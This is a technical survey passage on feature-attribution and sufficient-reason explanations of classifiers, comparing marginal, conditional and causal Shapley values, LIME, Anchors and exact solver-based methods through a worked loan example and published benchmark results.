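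Later tests also suggest that a factor's necessity and sufficiency can differ in practice. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) studied the three factors that language models named as most important for their own decisions. They changed each factor to measure its necessity and masked the other factors to measure its sufficiency. When eight models matched 100 invented clients with financial advisors, the correlation between the necessity and sufficiency rankings ranged from 0.18 to 0.35 across models. When the models rated risky prompts, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.87. The rankings are coarse because each covers only three factors, but a factor whose change altered the decision was often not the one that best preserved it when the others were masked.

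Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, tested LENS on four datasets. Their measure multiplies the chance of a confident prediction inside a region by the chance of not getting one outside it. LENS scored between 0.25 and 0.51, and their own method between 0.75 and 0.99. But to score LENS, they turned the features it selected into ranges around their average values and evaluated those ranges on the whole population. LENS explains single decisions with specific conditions, so its low scores may result more from this conversion than from LENS itself.

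### What a reader can infer about a changed input

The approved applicant might ask what would happen after paying off the loan or losing the steady income. The lender's formula gives 0.9 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

The sufficient reason {income} means that the loan applicant would still be approved whatever the other features were. But losing a feature in a sufficient reason doesn't always reverse the decision, because another sufficient reason may still hold. Luna, the applicant whom the university's model admitted, could have failed the exam and still got in on her grades, work experience and hometown. The loan applicant needs the contrastive reason, which here is also {income}, to know that losing the income would lead to a rejection.

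A feature set with only a high probability of the same decision supports a weaker inference. The same-decision probability of 0.9 for {loan} describes people who share the loan as a group and is not a prediction for one of them after a particular change. For example, if the applicant loses the steady income but keeps the loan, rejection is certain.

For a yes-or-no feature, the removal test of Khosravi and colleagues gives the right direction of its effect if only that feature changes, as in the loan example. LIME's score of −0.20 also gives the right size, but only because the lender's formula is linear and the surrogate fits it exactly. For the patient with fever and cough, even the sign of LIME's score depended on the kernel width.

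Shapley values require more careful interpretation. The marginal Shapley value of −0.10 compares the applicant's one loan with the average of half a loan, so paying off the loan would raise the score by 0.20, not 0.10.

With conditional removal, even the sign is no guide to the effect of a change. The applicant's loan has a value of +0.06. For someone with steady income and no loan, who scores 0.9, the lack of a loan has a value of

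½ × (0.36 − 0.50) + ½ × (0.90 − 0.72) = +0.02,

where 0.36 is the average score of people without a loan. Having a loan and not having one both count in favour of approval, each for a different person with the same income. An applicant who kept the loan because of its positive value would give up 0.2 of the score.

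## Should a model be judged on unrealistic inputs?

Marginal removal gave the existing loan the same sign as in the lender's formula, but it did so by scoring many applicants with a loan and no steady income, a combination that is rare in the population. The lender's formula is simple enough that it still gives sensible scores for such applicants, but a neural network may not.

In some data, the altered inputs are impossible. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a model with three features, the third of which is the product of the other two. If an instance has the values 2, 0.5 and 1, removing the third feature marginally keeps the 2 and 0.5 but replaces the 1 with products from other rows, such as −3. The model wasn't trained on such inputs, so its outputs for them reveal little about its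 normal behaviour, and an explanation that averages over these outputs depends partly on how the model extrapolates. If the model behaves differently on unrealistic inputs than on real ones, the explanation can mislead people who rely on it.

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) measured how often unrealistic inputs spoil an explanation. The experiment used 10,000 generated inputs with 20 features each. In 99% of the inputs, all the features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features were noisy readings of the opposite value. A forest of decision trees learned to detect the outliers without error. Because these five features make an input an outlier, a correct explanation should give them the five largest Shapley values.

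With marginal removal, a quarter of the explanations failed this test at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest, while far fewer failed with conditional removal. Marginal removal failed more often because it mixed readings of 0 with readings of 1, so many copies looked like outliers even without the five odd features. But the test favoured conditional removal, because Frye and colleagues knew the data distribution exactly and judged explanations by how the data came about rather than by what the forest did with each feature.

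### What the function itself uses

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend marginal removal by distinguishing a person's features from a program's inputs. Suppose an employee types an application into the lender's software. Steady income and loans tend to occur together in the population, but typing a 1 into the income field does not change the loan field. To measure the income field's effect on the score, one sets that field by hand, lets the loan field vary as it usually does, and averages the resulting scores. Marginal removal computes this average.

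The missing inputs keep their dependence on each other, because nobody has intervened on them. The argument's only causal assumption is that the program's inputs cause its output. On this view, the unrealistic combinations are intended, because setting the values independently shows what the function itself uses. Conditional removal adds a second effect, because learning that someone has a steady income changes what we expect in the loan field.

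Lundberg and Lee saw marginal removal as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that it is the right definition of SHAP, and that attempts to improve SHAP with better conditional estimates make it worse.

Janzing and colleagues also compared the two rules on linear models, taking a feature's weight times its distance from the mean as the right answer. Marginal removal came closer, but for a linear model this answer is the marginal Shapley value, so marginal removal could differ from it only through sampling error. The choice of standard largely decided the result both here, where it came from the function, and in the work of Frye and colleagues, where it came from the data.

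### A feature that the model never reads

The strongest argument for marginal removal is an example in which the function ignores one of its inputs. Suppose the lender changes the formula so that the score is 0.9 with steady income and 0.1 without. The application form still asks about existing loans, but the model never reads the answer. The population is the same as before, so nine in ten loan holders have steady income. For an applicant with both, the values are:

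| Features kept | Marginal | Conditional | Same-decision probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income and loan | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Income only | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Loan only | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.9 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With marginal removal, the Shapley values are 0.4 for income and 0 for the loan. With conditional removal, they are

income: ½ × (0.90 − 0.50) + ½ × (0.90 − 0.82) = 0.24

loan: ½ × (0.82 − 0.50) + ½ × (0.90 − 0.90) = 0.16.

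Every loan holder gets the same 0.16 for the loan, including those whom the model declines for lack of steady income.

The problem also affects feature sets. Under the data distribution, fixing {loan} preserves the approval with a probability of 0.9, so {loan} meets a 90% guarantee. {loan} and {income} each contain one feature, so a search for the smallest set could return either. A feature that the model does not use can therefore count as a sufficient explanation. The method of Wang and colleagues would still choose {income}, because it selects the set with the highest expected prediction, which is 0.9 for {income} and 0.82 for {loan}. A strict sufficient reason can include an unused feature only if logical constraints on the inputs tie that feature to one that the model uses.

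Kumar and colleagues show that conditional Shapley values also depend on which features one lists. If the lender's database stores the loan twice, income gets 0.19 and each copy of the loan gets 0.11. The two copies together now get more credit than income, even though the model never reads the loan field. With marginal removal, income still gets 0.4 and each copy gets 0.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) reports the same effect in health data on about 25,000 people. A linear model predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Conditional removal gave credit to body mass index, which the model did not use, and reduced the credit given to the other features.

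They see a use for this. A lender might leave a sensitive feature such as ethnicity out of a model that reads postcodes. A conditional Shapley value for ethnicity could reveal that the scores still depend on it indirectly, while the marginal value would be zero. (Checking which inputs correlate with ethnicity would also reveal this, as Chen and colleagues point out.)

### Different explanations for different uses

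*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (Michiels, De Vos and Suykens, 2023) describes a risk model that uses only the first of two related features. The formula and the data can be identical in a court and a hospital, but the two settings call for different explanations. In the court, the first feature is whether a convict has offended before and the second is race, and the convict should learn that the model used only the criminal record. In the hospital, the first feature is a high heart rate and the second is obesity. The patient would benefit from learning that obesity matters, because losing weight could lower the heart rate and with it the predicted risk of a heart attack.

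Their solution splits the conditional Shapley value into a direct and an indirect part. When a feature becomes known, the direct part is the change in the average score from entering its value while leaving the distribution of the missing features unchanged. The indirect part is the further change from updating that distribution given the new value.

For the lender that ignores loans, income's 0.24 is all direct and the loan's 0.16 is all indirect. Under the original formula, which subtracts 0.2 for a loan, the loan's conditional value of +0.06 splits into a direct part of −0.06 and an indirect part of +0.12 through income. The applicant would see both that the loan lowers the score and that it suggests steady income. The direct part is smaller in magnitude than the marginal value of −0.10 because the missing features are still drawn from their distribution given the known ones. The direct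 parts do not add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the mean.

Conditional removal gives the hospital's patient useful advice only if obesity itself raises the heart rate. If a third factor causes both, the conditional value is the same, but losing weight might not help. In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) therefore ask how the missing features would respond if someone changed the known ones in the real world. In the loan population, steady income led earlier lenders to grant loans. Giving someone a loan would not give them steady income, so the causal values for the lender that ignores loans are 0.4 and 0, as with marginal removal. If loans instead helped people start businesses that paid them a steady income, and this explained the whole association, the causal values would be 0.24 and 0.16. Calculating causal values requires knowing the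 direction of the influence, which the loan table does not show.

Chen and colleagues compared marginal and conditional removal in two case studies. The first, which they call "true to the model", used a logistic regression that predicts whether borrowers on Lending Club will default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value, set up to ten of them, one at a time, to the population mean, and recorded how much the predicted log-odds of default fell. The log-odds fell much further when the ranking came from marginal removal.

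This result was inevitable for a linear model, because a feature's marginal Shapley value is exactly the amount by which the log-odds fall when the feature moves to its mean. A conditional ranking places some features near the top only because they are correlated with features the model uses, and changing these correlated features has little or no effect. The result still shows why a declined applicant who wants a different decision from this model should not rely on conditional values. It is less informative about what the applicant can do, since people often cannot change one feature without changing others.

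In the second case study, "true to the data", Chen and colleagues used the model only to learn about biology. They took the activity of 1,000 genes in real leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response by adding up the activity of 40 of those genes and some noise. They then fitted a Lasso regression, which tends to use one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional removal ranked more of the 40 true genes near the top because it assigned importance to genes that the model had dropped.

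Changing the model also spread the credit. Elastic Net, a regression that shares weight among correlated genes, did about as well with marginal removal as Lasso did with conditional removal. Fitting Elastic Net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the use, and that marginal removal suits most applications, where people want an explanation of the model itself. Watson (2022), in *Rational Shapley Values*, agrees that marginal, conditional and causal removal suit different questions, and that the right one depends on who is asking and why. Michiels and colleagues accept the distinction but object to the labels, because conditional values reflect the model as well as the data.

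*cc-Shapley* (2026) challenges using conditional removal for scientific discovery, even with only two features. Suppose a disease and an unrelated condition both raise the same blood marker. Once we know the marker's level, the unrelated condition becomes informative about the disease, because it offers another explanation for a high level. Conditional removal can then give the unrelated condition credit. The paper's remedy again requires knowing what causes what. The marker is an effect of the disease, but in the leukaemia study no gene could be an effect of the response, because the response was constructed as a sum of genes.

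### When the model of the population is wrong

The quality of conditional removal depends on its model of the population. The simplest model averages the classifier's score over the data rows that match the instance on the known features. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) point out in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* that if each of the instance's values is unique in the data, every feature gets the same Shapley value, including any that the classifier does not use. This happens because any single known feature matches only the instance's own row, so the average changes from the population mean to the instance's score as soon as one feature is known.

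To avoid unrealistic inputs, Frye and colleagues tested a generative model of the population and a second network trained to predict the classifier's output from the known features. They compared each method's predictions with the classifier's outputs on complete test inputs. The error cannot reach zero, because the known features do not fully determine the output.

| Data | Marginal draws | Generative model | Second network | Matching rows |
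|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 | 0.0436 |
| Abalone (age of shellfish) | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 | – |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 | – |
| MNIST (digits) | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 | – |

The drug data have only ten yes-or-no features, so enough rows match for the last column to give a reliable benchmark. The second network came very close to it. The other datasets have no such benchmark, so we know only that both learned methods beat marginal draws. The second network needed about a tenth as many queries as the generative model, but it needs retraining for every classifier.

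Yeh and colleagues prove that a second network that fits its training data perfectly reproduces the matching-rows average, along with its equal Shapley values. Limits on the network's flexibility can prevent this, and Frye and colleagues measured their errors on test data, where a network that had only memorised its training data would do badly. But the network learns only from the classifier's outputs on real rows, so the explanation would stay the same if the classifier changed on all other inputs, including plausible ones missing from the data. Sampling from an explicit model of the population avoids this problem, but Yeh and colleagues estimate that it takes 10 to 100 queries for each feature set instead of one. They propose a compromise that uses a baseline and accounts for how probable each altered input is.

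### Filling in images realistically

Some perturbation methods keep the procedure of LIME or Anchors but use a generative model to make the altered copies of the input look realistic. The model fills in the removed parts based on what remains of the input, so these methods move from marginal towards conditional removal.

*Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) applies this idea to LIME for images. LIME normally replaces a removed patch with its average colour. If the patch already has a fairly uniform colour, this changes little, and the outline can still reveal the object. For a photo that a network labelled "band-aid", Lindl and colleagues tried eight rules for choosing the replacement colour, and none of them made the plaster the most important patch. The plaster did rank as most important with their own method, LILI, which uses an inpainting network, LaMa, to fill the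 removed patches with something plausible.

The inpainting network can restore the object that was meant to be removed. In a photo of rose hips, the removed patches left thin edges of the fruit, which LaMa used to paint the rose hips back in, so the classifier remained confident. LILI therefore removes a few extra pixels around each patch.

The table compares it with LIME and with LIME-G, which uses an older inpainting network. Distance from real images is the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the features that an image network computes for real and altered photos. The crop score is better when an explanation picks out a small part of the image from which the classifier can still recognise the class. The table gives each method's best average crop score. Agreement measures how similarly repeated runs rank the patches, with 1 for identical rankings.

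| Method | Distance from real images (lower is better) | Crop score (lower is better) | Agreement between runs | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 30.5 | −1.63 | 0.889 | 4.4 |
| LIME-G | 56.5 | −1.74 | 0.723 | about 9 |
| LILI | 6.7 | −1.82 | 0.852 | about 12 |

The copies are much more realistic, but the explanations are only slightly better. The crop scores come from 100 images, and the middle half of the scores spans more than a full point for every method, far more than the 0.19 difference between LIME and LILI. Realism and explanation quality are also only loosely related, since LIME-G had the least realistic copies and still beat LIME on the crop score. LILI did best with a margin of three pixels. A margin of eight pixels successfully removed the rose hips, but LILI's average was worse than with no margin.

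GANchors does something similar for Anchors. David and colleagues use a generative adversarial network, which turns a list of random numbers into a realistic image. To test a rule that keeps certain patches, they search for numbers that produce an image roughly matching those patches, then paste the original patches into that image. They tried this on ten handwritten digits, each divided into 15 patches. The average anchor shrank from 4.2 patches to 1.6, and precision rose from 0.982 to 0.993. The time per explanation also rose, from about five seconds to more than a minute and a half, even with a second network to speed up the search, and an early version took 35 minutes.

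The two precision figures were measured on different kinds of copies, so the increase does not show that the new anchors are better. If the kept patches contain a curve that occurs only in a 2, the generative network will usually complete the image as a 2. The label then stays the same even if the classifier ignores that curve and relies on other strokes. David and colleagues concede that this weakens the explanation, because a patch may only be correlated with the pixels that matter. The curve would then be like the unread loan, which keeps the approval with probability 0.9 because of the income that usually comes with it.

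### Filling in text with a language model

Deleting words from a sentence usually makes it ungrammatical. An earlier method, LLiMe, has a language model paraphrase the whole text instead, but a paraphrase changes many words at once, so it is hard to tell which change affected the score. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) keeps some words unchanged and has the language model fill only the gaps. It makes 20 copies of each text, and the language model tries to preserve the classifier's label in half of them and reverse it in the other half. A linear surrogate then gives each word a coefficient, as in LIME.

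The method was tested on 150 short texts that the classifiers had labelled correctly, 50 from each of three datasets. People had marked the words that justified each label. The table gives the probability that a marked word gets a higher score than an unmarked one, where 0.5 is chance. Integrated Gradients needs access to the model's internals.

| Method | Film reviews | Toxic posts | Ungrammatical sentences |
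|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM did best on all three datasets. Mihaila and colleagues attribute LIME's poor results to broken text, but this cannot be the whole reason. SHAP also removes words, and on ungrammatical sentences it scored 0.544, not far below LIME-LLM. If the broken text carried no information, LIME would score near 0.5, but it scored 0.255, which means it tended to rank the marked words last. On a second measure, which puts more weight on the highest-ranked words, SHAP beat LIME-LLM on the film reviews by 0.455 to 0.425.

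Each explanation takes one call to a large language model, which costs far more than deleting words. The score also depends on which language model is used. The results above are for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With GPT-4.1, the score fell from 0.681 to 0.578 on film reviews and from 0.627 to 0.550 on toxic posts.

The copies are fluent, but they are not a sample of realistic texts, because the language model is given a target label. It also tends to replace words that already seem important, such as strong expressions of sentiment. If it replaces a word mainly in copies meant to reverse the label, that word can get a large coefficient even if the classifier ignores it, because other replacements in those copies may have changed the score.

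Agreement with people's markings is also an imperfect test of whether an explanation describes the classifier. The newsgroup classifier that relied on the word "Posting" got most of its labels right. An accurate explanation of its decisions would have to include that word, which would lower the explanation's agreement with people's markings.

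## Tests of sampled explanations against exact and distribution-based checks

One way to test a feature set against the classifier itself is to have a solver search for any input that shares the set's feature values but gets a different decision. Another is to draw realistic inputs that share those values and count how many get the same decision. Anchors did badly on the first test and sometimes well on the second, even on data from the same source.

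### Searching for a counterexample

Ignatiev and colleagues ran the first test on five datasets. For each, they trained boosted trees on 80% of the data, with 50 trees per class and a depth of three, and explained every distinct instance with both Anchors and LIME. They then fixed the features in each explanation and had a solver search all possible inputs for one with a different label. An explanation failed if the solver found such an input; otherwise, they checked whether it contained unnecessary features.

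LIME scores features, so someone has to decide how many of the top ones make up the explanation. Ignatiev and colleagues used as many features as an exact sufficient reason for the same instance contained.

| Dataset | Instances | Fails, Anchors | Fails, LIME | Holds with spare features, Anchors | Holds with spare features, LIME | Holds with none to spare, Anchors | Holds with none to spare, LIME |
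|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 5,579 | 80.5% | 61.3% | 1.6% | 7.9% | 17.9% | 30.8% |
| Lending | 4,414 | 3.0% | 24.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 97.0% | 75.6% |
| Recidivism | 3,696 | 99.4% | 94.1% | 0.4% | 4.6% | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| Compas | 778 | 84.4% | 71.9% | 1.7% | 20.6% | 13.9% | 7.5% |
| German credit | 1,000 | 99.7% | 85.3% | 0.2% | 14.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Length accounts for much of the difference between datasets. On German credit, Anchors' rules averaged 2.2 features. The smallest sufficient reasons averaged 6.3 and never had fewer than three, so any rule with one or two features was bound to fail. On Lending, the smallest reasons averaged only 1.4 features and Anchors' rules averaged 1.3, so a short rule could be a complete guarantee.

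LIME failed less often than Anchors on every dataset except Lending, but Ignatiev and colleagues gave it an advantage by supplying the right number of features. On German credit, LIME's explanations therefore had about nine features each, four times as many as Anchors used, and 85.3% of LIME's explanations still failed.

An Anchors explanation failed for the toy model that sorts animals into seven classes. The model labels the pit viper a reptile, and Anchors explained this with the rule "no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins". A toad also satisfies the rule, but the model labels it an amphibian. The toad has no tail, which gives it an amphibian score of 0.0079, and no venom, which lowers its reptile score to −0.0445. The rule omits tail and venom but includes hair and teeth, which the model never tests.

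The solver can also repair a failed rule. It runs the deletion algorithm but tries to free the features outside the rule first, so that the rule's own features are more likely to stay. For the pit viper, this gives the six-feature reason from the earlier example, which keeps milk and fins from the rule but drops hair and teeth. On four of the datasets, checking a rule took less than 0.2 seconds on average and repairing it took less than half a second. On German credit, a check took 1.3 seconds and a repair took 8.3.

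### Excluding inputs that cannot occur

The toad is a real animal in the dataset. But a solver may also return a vertebrate with six legs, and one such counterexample is enough to fail an explanation. In *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, Marques-Silva (2023) cites the failure rates for Anchors as evidence that explanations made without access to the model can mislead people. He acknowledges the objection that the test treats every input as possible.

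Yu and colleagues measured how much this assumption matters. They used 62 versions of 24 datasets, which differed in how they divided numerical features into intervals, and trained three kinds of model on each. One kind was the decision list, a chain of if-then-else rules. They tested every explanation twice, first against all inputs and then only against inputs that obeyed the rules they had learned from the training data. For LIME and SHAP, the explanation consisted of all features whose scores supported the decision. The table gives the share of explanations that passed:

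| Model | LIME, all inputs | LIME, possible inputs | SHAP, all inputs | SHAP, possible inputs | Anchors, all inputs | Anchors, possible inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision lists | 6% | 31% | 49% | 92% | 24% | 74% |
| Boosted trees | 38% | 61% | 73% | 94% | 14% | 73% |
| Binarized neural networks | 8% | 48% | 59% | 95% | 7% | 70% |

Most of Anchors' failures depended on inputs that broke the learned rules. With boosted trees, for example, excluding those inputs reduced the failure rate from 86% to 27%.

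An explanation that lists every feature always passes this test, and one that lists every supporting feature comes closer to that than a short rule does. SHAP's high pass rates therefore don't mean it is good at finding sufficient reasons. Yu and colleagues found that most of the passing explanations from all three methods were much longer than necessary.

The second test may also be too lenient. Each dataset has about 2,000 learned rules, and most have exceptions, so a realistic input could easily break at least one. The test would then ignore that input even if it was a counterexample.

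Marques-Silva also compares sufficient reasons with exact Shapley values, using small models. One model has four binary features and returns 1 if the fourth feature is 1 and exactly two of the first three are 1. When all four are 1, it returns 0. The only sufficient reason for this output is the first three features, because when they are all 1 the model returns 0 whatever the value of the fourth. If all inputs are equally likely, however, the Shapley values are −0.12 for each of the first three features and +0.17 for the fourth. The fourth feature therefore has the largest Shapley value even though it is not in any sufficient reason.

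Marques-Silva concludes that Shapley values can mislead people about which features matter. This is true for someone who reads only the size of each value, but the signs are consistent with the sufficient reason. A positive value here counts towards an output of 1, and the model can return 1 only if the fourth feature is 1. The fourth feature therefore counts against the actual output of 0, so it is not part of the sufficient reason, just as the loan was not.

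### Counting decisions among realistic inputs

Wang and colleagues ran the second kind of test, using a probabilistic circuit as the model of the population. Their first classifier was a forest of six trees that distinguished handwritten 3s from 5s with 98.6% accuracy. They explained 50 random test images with their own method and with Anchors, which had a precision target of 0.95. For each explanation, they used the circuit to generate 10,000 images that shared the explanation's pixels, then counted how many got the same label as the original image.

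| Explanation | Same-decision probability |
|---|---|
| Anchors | 0.66 |
| Wang and colleagues, same number of pixels as Anchors | 0.86 |
| Wang and colleagues, 10 pixels | 0.99 |
| Wang and colleagues, 20 pixels | 1.00 |

An empty rule, which fixes no pixels, would give a probability of about one half, because 3s and 5s are about equally common. Anchors' result is closer to this than to the target. Wang and colleagues attribute such overconfidence to the difference between Anchors' altered copies and realistic data.

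The comparison favours the paper's own method, because that method chose its pixels with the same circuit that later generated the test images. This could account for part of the gap between 0.86 and 0.66, but Anchors' shortfall from 0.95 is probably too large to be just an artefact of the circuit.

The results were quite different on Adult, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Wang and colleagues cut the number of features from 14 to 11 so they could find the smallest exact reasons by brute force.

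| Explanation | Average number of features | Same-decision probability |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest exact reason | 4.30 | 1.00 |
| Anchors | 2.02 | 0.98 |
| Wang and colleagues, about the same size as Anchors | 2.17 | 0.97 |
| Wang and colleagues, at most 1 feature | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Wang and colleagues, at most 2 features | 2.00 | 0.95 |
| Wang and colleagues, at most 3 features | 2.99 | 0.98 |

Anchors exceeded its target here and did at least as well as the method designed for this test. One reason may be that Adult is easier. About three quarters of the people in it earn less than $50,000, so for most of them even an empty rule would keep the decision fairly often. Adult also has far fewer features than an image has pixels. Neighbouring pixels depend strongly on each other, and Anchors' copies don't preserve that dependence.

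### How Anchors can fail and pass on Adult

On Adult, 80.5% of Anchors' rules failed the solver's test, yet the average same-decision probability was 0.98. These results are compatible because the solver's test fails any rule that has an exception, whether the rule has one unrealistic exception or is wrong half the time. For example, if one rule in five has no exceptions and the other four are each wrong on 2.5% of realistic inputs, 80% of the rules fail the solver's test, but the average same-decision probability is still 0.98.

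The two figures come from different rules, though. Ignatiev and colleagues explained a model with 50 trees per class and 12 features, and Anchors' rules used 2.8 features on average. Wang and colleagues explained a model with six deeper trees and 11 features, and Anchors' rules used 2.0 on average. Neither paper applied both tests to the same rules, so we don't know how common the solver's counterexamples were among realistic people.

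Each test also favours the method of the researchers who ran it. An exact sufficient reason passes the solver's test by definition. Wang and colleagues choose sets that maximise the expected prediction, and such sets usually have a high same-decision probability.

An intermediate check counts a rule's exceptions among all possible inputs instead of stopping at the first. Marques-Silva cites earlier work that did this and found wrong predictions fairly likely. But a plain count gives an impossible combination of features as much weight as a common one, so it can't replace a test on realistic data.

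### Comparing rules with all the exact reasons

An instance can have many sufficient reasons, but the tests so far check each explanation separately. In *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (2020), Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues listed all the sufficient reasons for a decision and checked whether Anchors and SHAP picked the features that appeared most often in those reasons.

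Naive Bayes makes such a list feasible because each feature contributes a separate term to the log-odds. In one example, a model predicts whether a listener is young from whether they like each of four radio stations. For a listener who likes only the first and third stations, the log-odds favour "young" by 2.56. Changing the answer for the first station could lower them by 6.43, for the second by 5.90, and for the fourth by 2.49. Changing the third could not lower them, because liking that station counts against "young". The third and fourth answers can therefore vary without changing the prediction, since together they lower the log-odds by at most 2.49. The first two answers form the smallest sufficient reason.

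A similar search through the sorted features lists the remaining reasons. On 37 datasets, Marques-Silva and colleagues found an average of about 29,000 reasons per instance, even though they stopped at a million. Listing them took 0.23 seconds on average.

They compared these lists with Anchors and SHAP on Adult and on Spambase, a set of emails. If Anchors' rule had three features, they took the three features that appeared in the most reasons and counted how many were in the rule. For SHAP, they compared the top five features with the five most common ones. The features chosen by both methods overlapped substantially with the most common features in most cases, but Anchors had no overlap in more than 2,000 instances.

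Marques-Silva and colleagues call this measure heuristic and suggest that a rule with no overlap is less trustworthy, but such a rule can still guarantee the prediction. If one feature is a sufficient reason by itself, no other sufficient reason contains it, so it appears in only one of perhaps thousands. Anchors could return exactly that feature and score zero. Some overlap is also likely by chance when there are few features. Two random sets of five features drawn from 12 share about two on average.

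### Running times

For small models, the exact methods were often faster than the sampling methods. The table combines average times per explanation from Marques-Silva and colleagues for naive Bayes and from Yu and colleagues for the other models:

| Model | Exact reason | LIME | SHAP | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | less than 0.0001 s | – | 99.6 s | 1.55 s |
| Decision lists | 0.002 s | 3.8 s | 42.6 s | 3.8 s |
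| Boosted trees | 0.08 s | 0.10 s | 0.006 s | 0.35 s |
| Binarized neural networks | 0.20 s | 15.6 s | 183.1 s | 11.4 s |

The boosted trees had 25 trees per class, and the largest networks had only 64, 32 and 24 units in their main hidden layers. Exact methods slow down sharply as models grow. Ignatiev and colleagues used 50 trees per class on German credit, and finding a smallest reason already took about a minute. The naive Bayes figure also depends on the classifier being a simple sum, so an exact method has almost nothing to search.

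On the images of 3s and 5s, Wang and colleagues reported that Anchors took 454 seconds and their own method took 45 seconds to find sets of the same size. Their search ran on 16 processor threads, so the difference in total computation may be much smaller.

### Do people predict a model better from rules or from weights?

A feature set can pass both tests and still be of little use to the reader. User studies measure usefulness by showing people explanations and asking them to predict the model's output on other inputs.

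In *Nothing Else Matters*, Ribeiro and colleagues argue that rules should help people more than weights do because a rule shows when it applies. Readers can check whether a rule's condition, such as "no education beyond high school", holds for another person, but if a weight shows that one person's education lowers the predicted income, they cannot tell how far this extends to others. Ribeiro and colleagues propose measuring how often people think they can predict the output, how often those predictions are right, and how much effort they take.

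Ribeiro and colleagues first compared rules with LIME's linear models using simulated readers on Adult and on hospital readmissions. The simulated reader applied a rule whenever its conditions held, and applied LIME's linear model to every input within a chosen distance of the instance. Whenever both covered the same share of inputs, the rules gave more accurate predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the data suited rules well, since two simple rules covered 81% of the hospital data. Real readers of LIME also aren't told how far from the instance to apply its model.

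Ribeiro and colleagues report in *Anchors* that study participants who saw rules predicted a model's behaviour on unseen inputs more precisely and with less effort than those who saw linear explanations or none. This is direct evidence for rules, but it comes from the method's inventors.

A later study by Menon, Zaman and Srivastava (2023), who proposed a rival method, was much less favourable. Their method, *MaNtLE*, is a language model trained to describe a classifier in a sentence from about ten of its predictions. They recruited 23 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to predict the outputs of models trained on five features of the Adult dataset. The workers made predictions for test inputs and for altered copies of them, before and after seeing explanations.

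| Explanation | Predictions improved | Predictions got worse | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 15% | 38% | 47% |
| Anchors | 19% | 31% | 50% |
| MaNtLE | 46% | 19% | 35% |

Both LIME and Anchors made predictions worse more often than they improved them. Anchors' rules did slightly better than LIME's weights, but with so few workers, a difference of four percentage points in improvement could easily be chance. The study also suited MaNtLE better, because MaNtLE describes how a classifier treats a group of inputs, while LIME and Anchors each start from a single decision.

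Menon and colleagues also asked 25 people with at least some university education to rate the explanations from 1 to 5. For overall preference, LIME averaged 2.16 and MaNtLE averaged 3.44. Participants found Anchors' rules informative but disliked how few cases they covered.

Limited coverage may help explain why the two studies disagree about rules. The measures in *Nothing Else Matters* allow people to decline to predict when a rule doesn't apply, so a narrow rule does not lower their precision. People who have to predict every case may apply the rule where it doesn't hold, or guess.

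In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues write that sufficient and contrastive reasons improve people's predictions more than additive scores do. They cite three earlier papers, including *Anchors*, and their statement adds no evidence beyond theirs. There is little evidence from people, and even less about exact reasons. Neither the Anchors study nor the MaNtLE study compared sampled rules with exact sufficient reasons, so they leave open whether an applicant in the German credit data would be better off with a guarantee that lists six features or with a two-feature rule that has exceptions.
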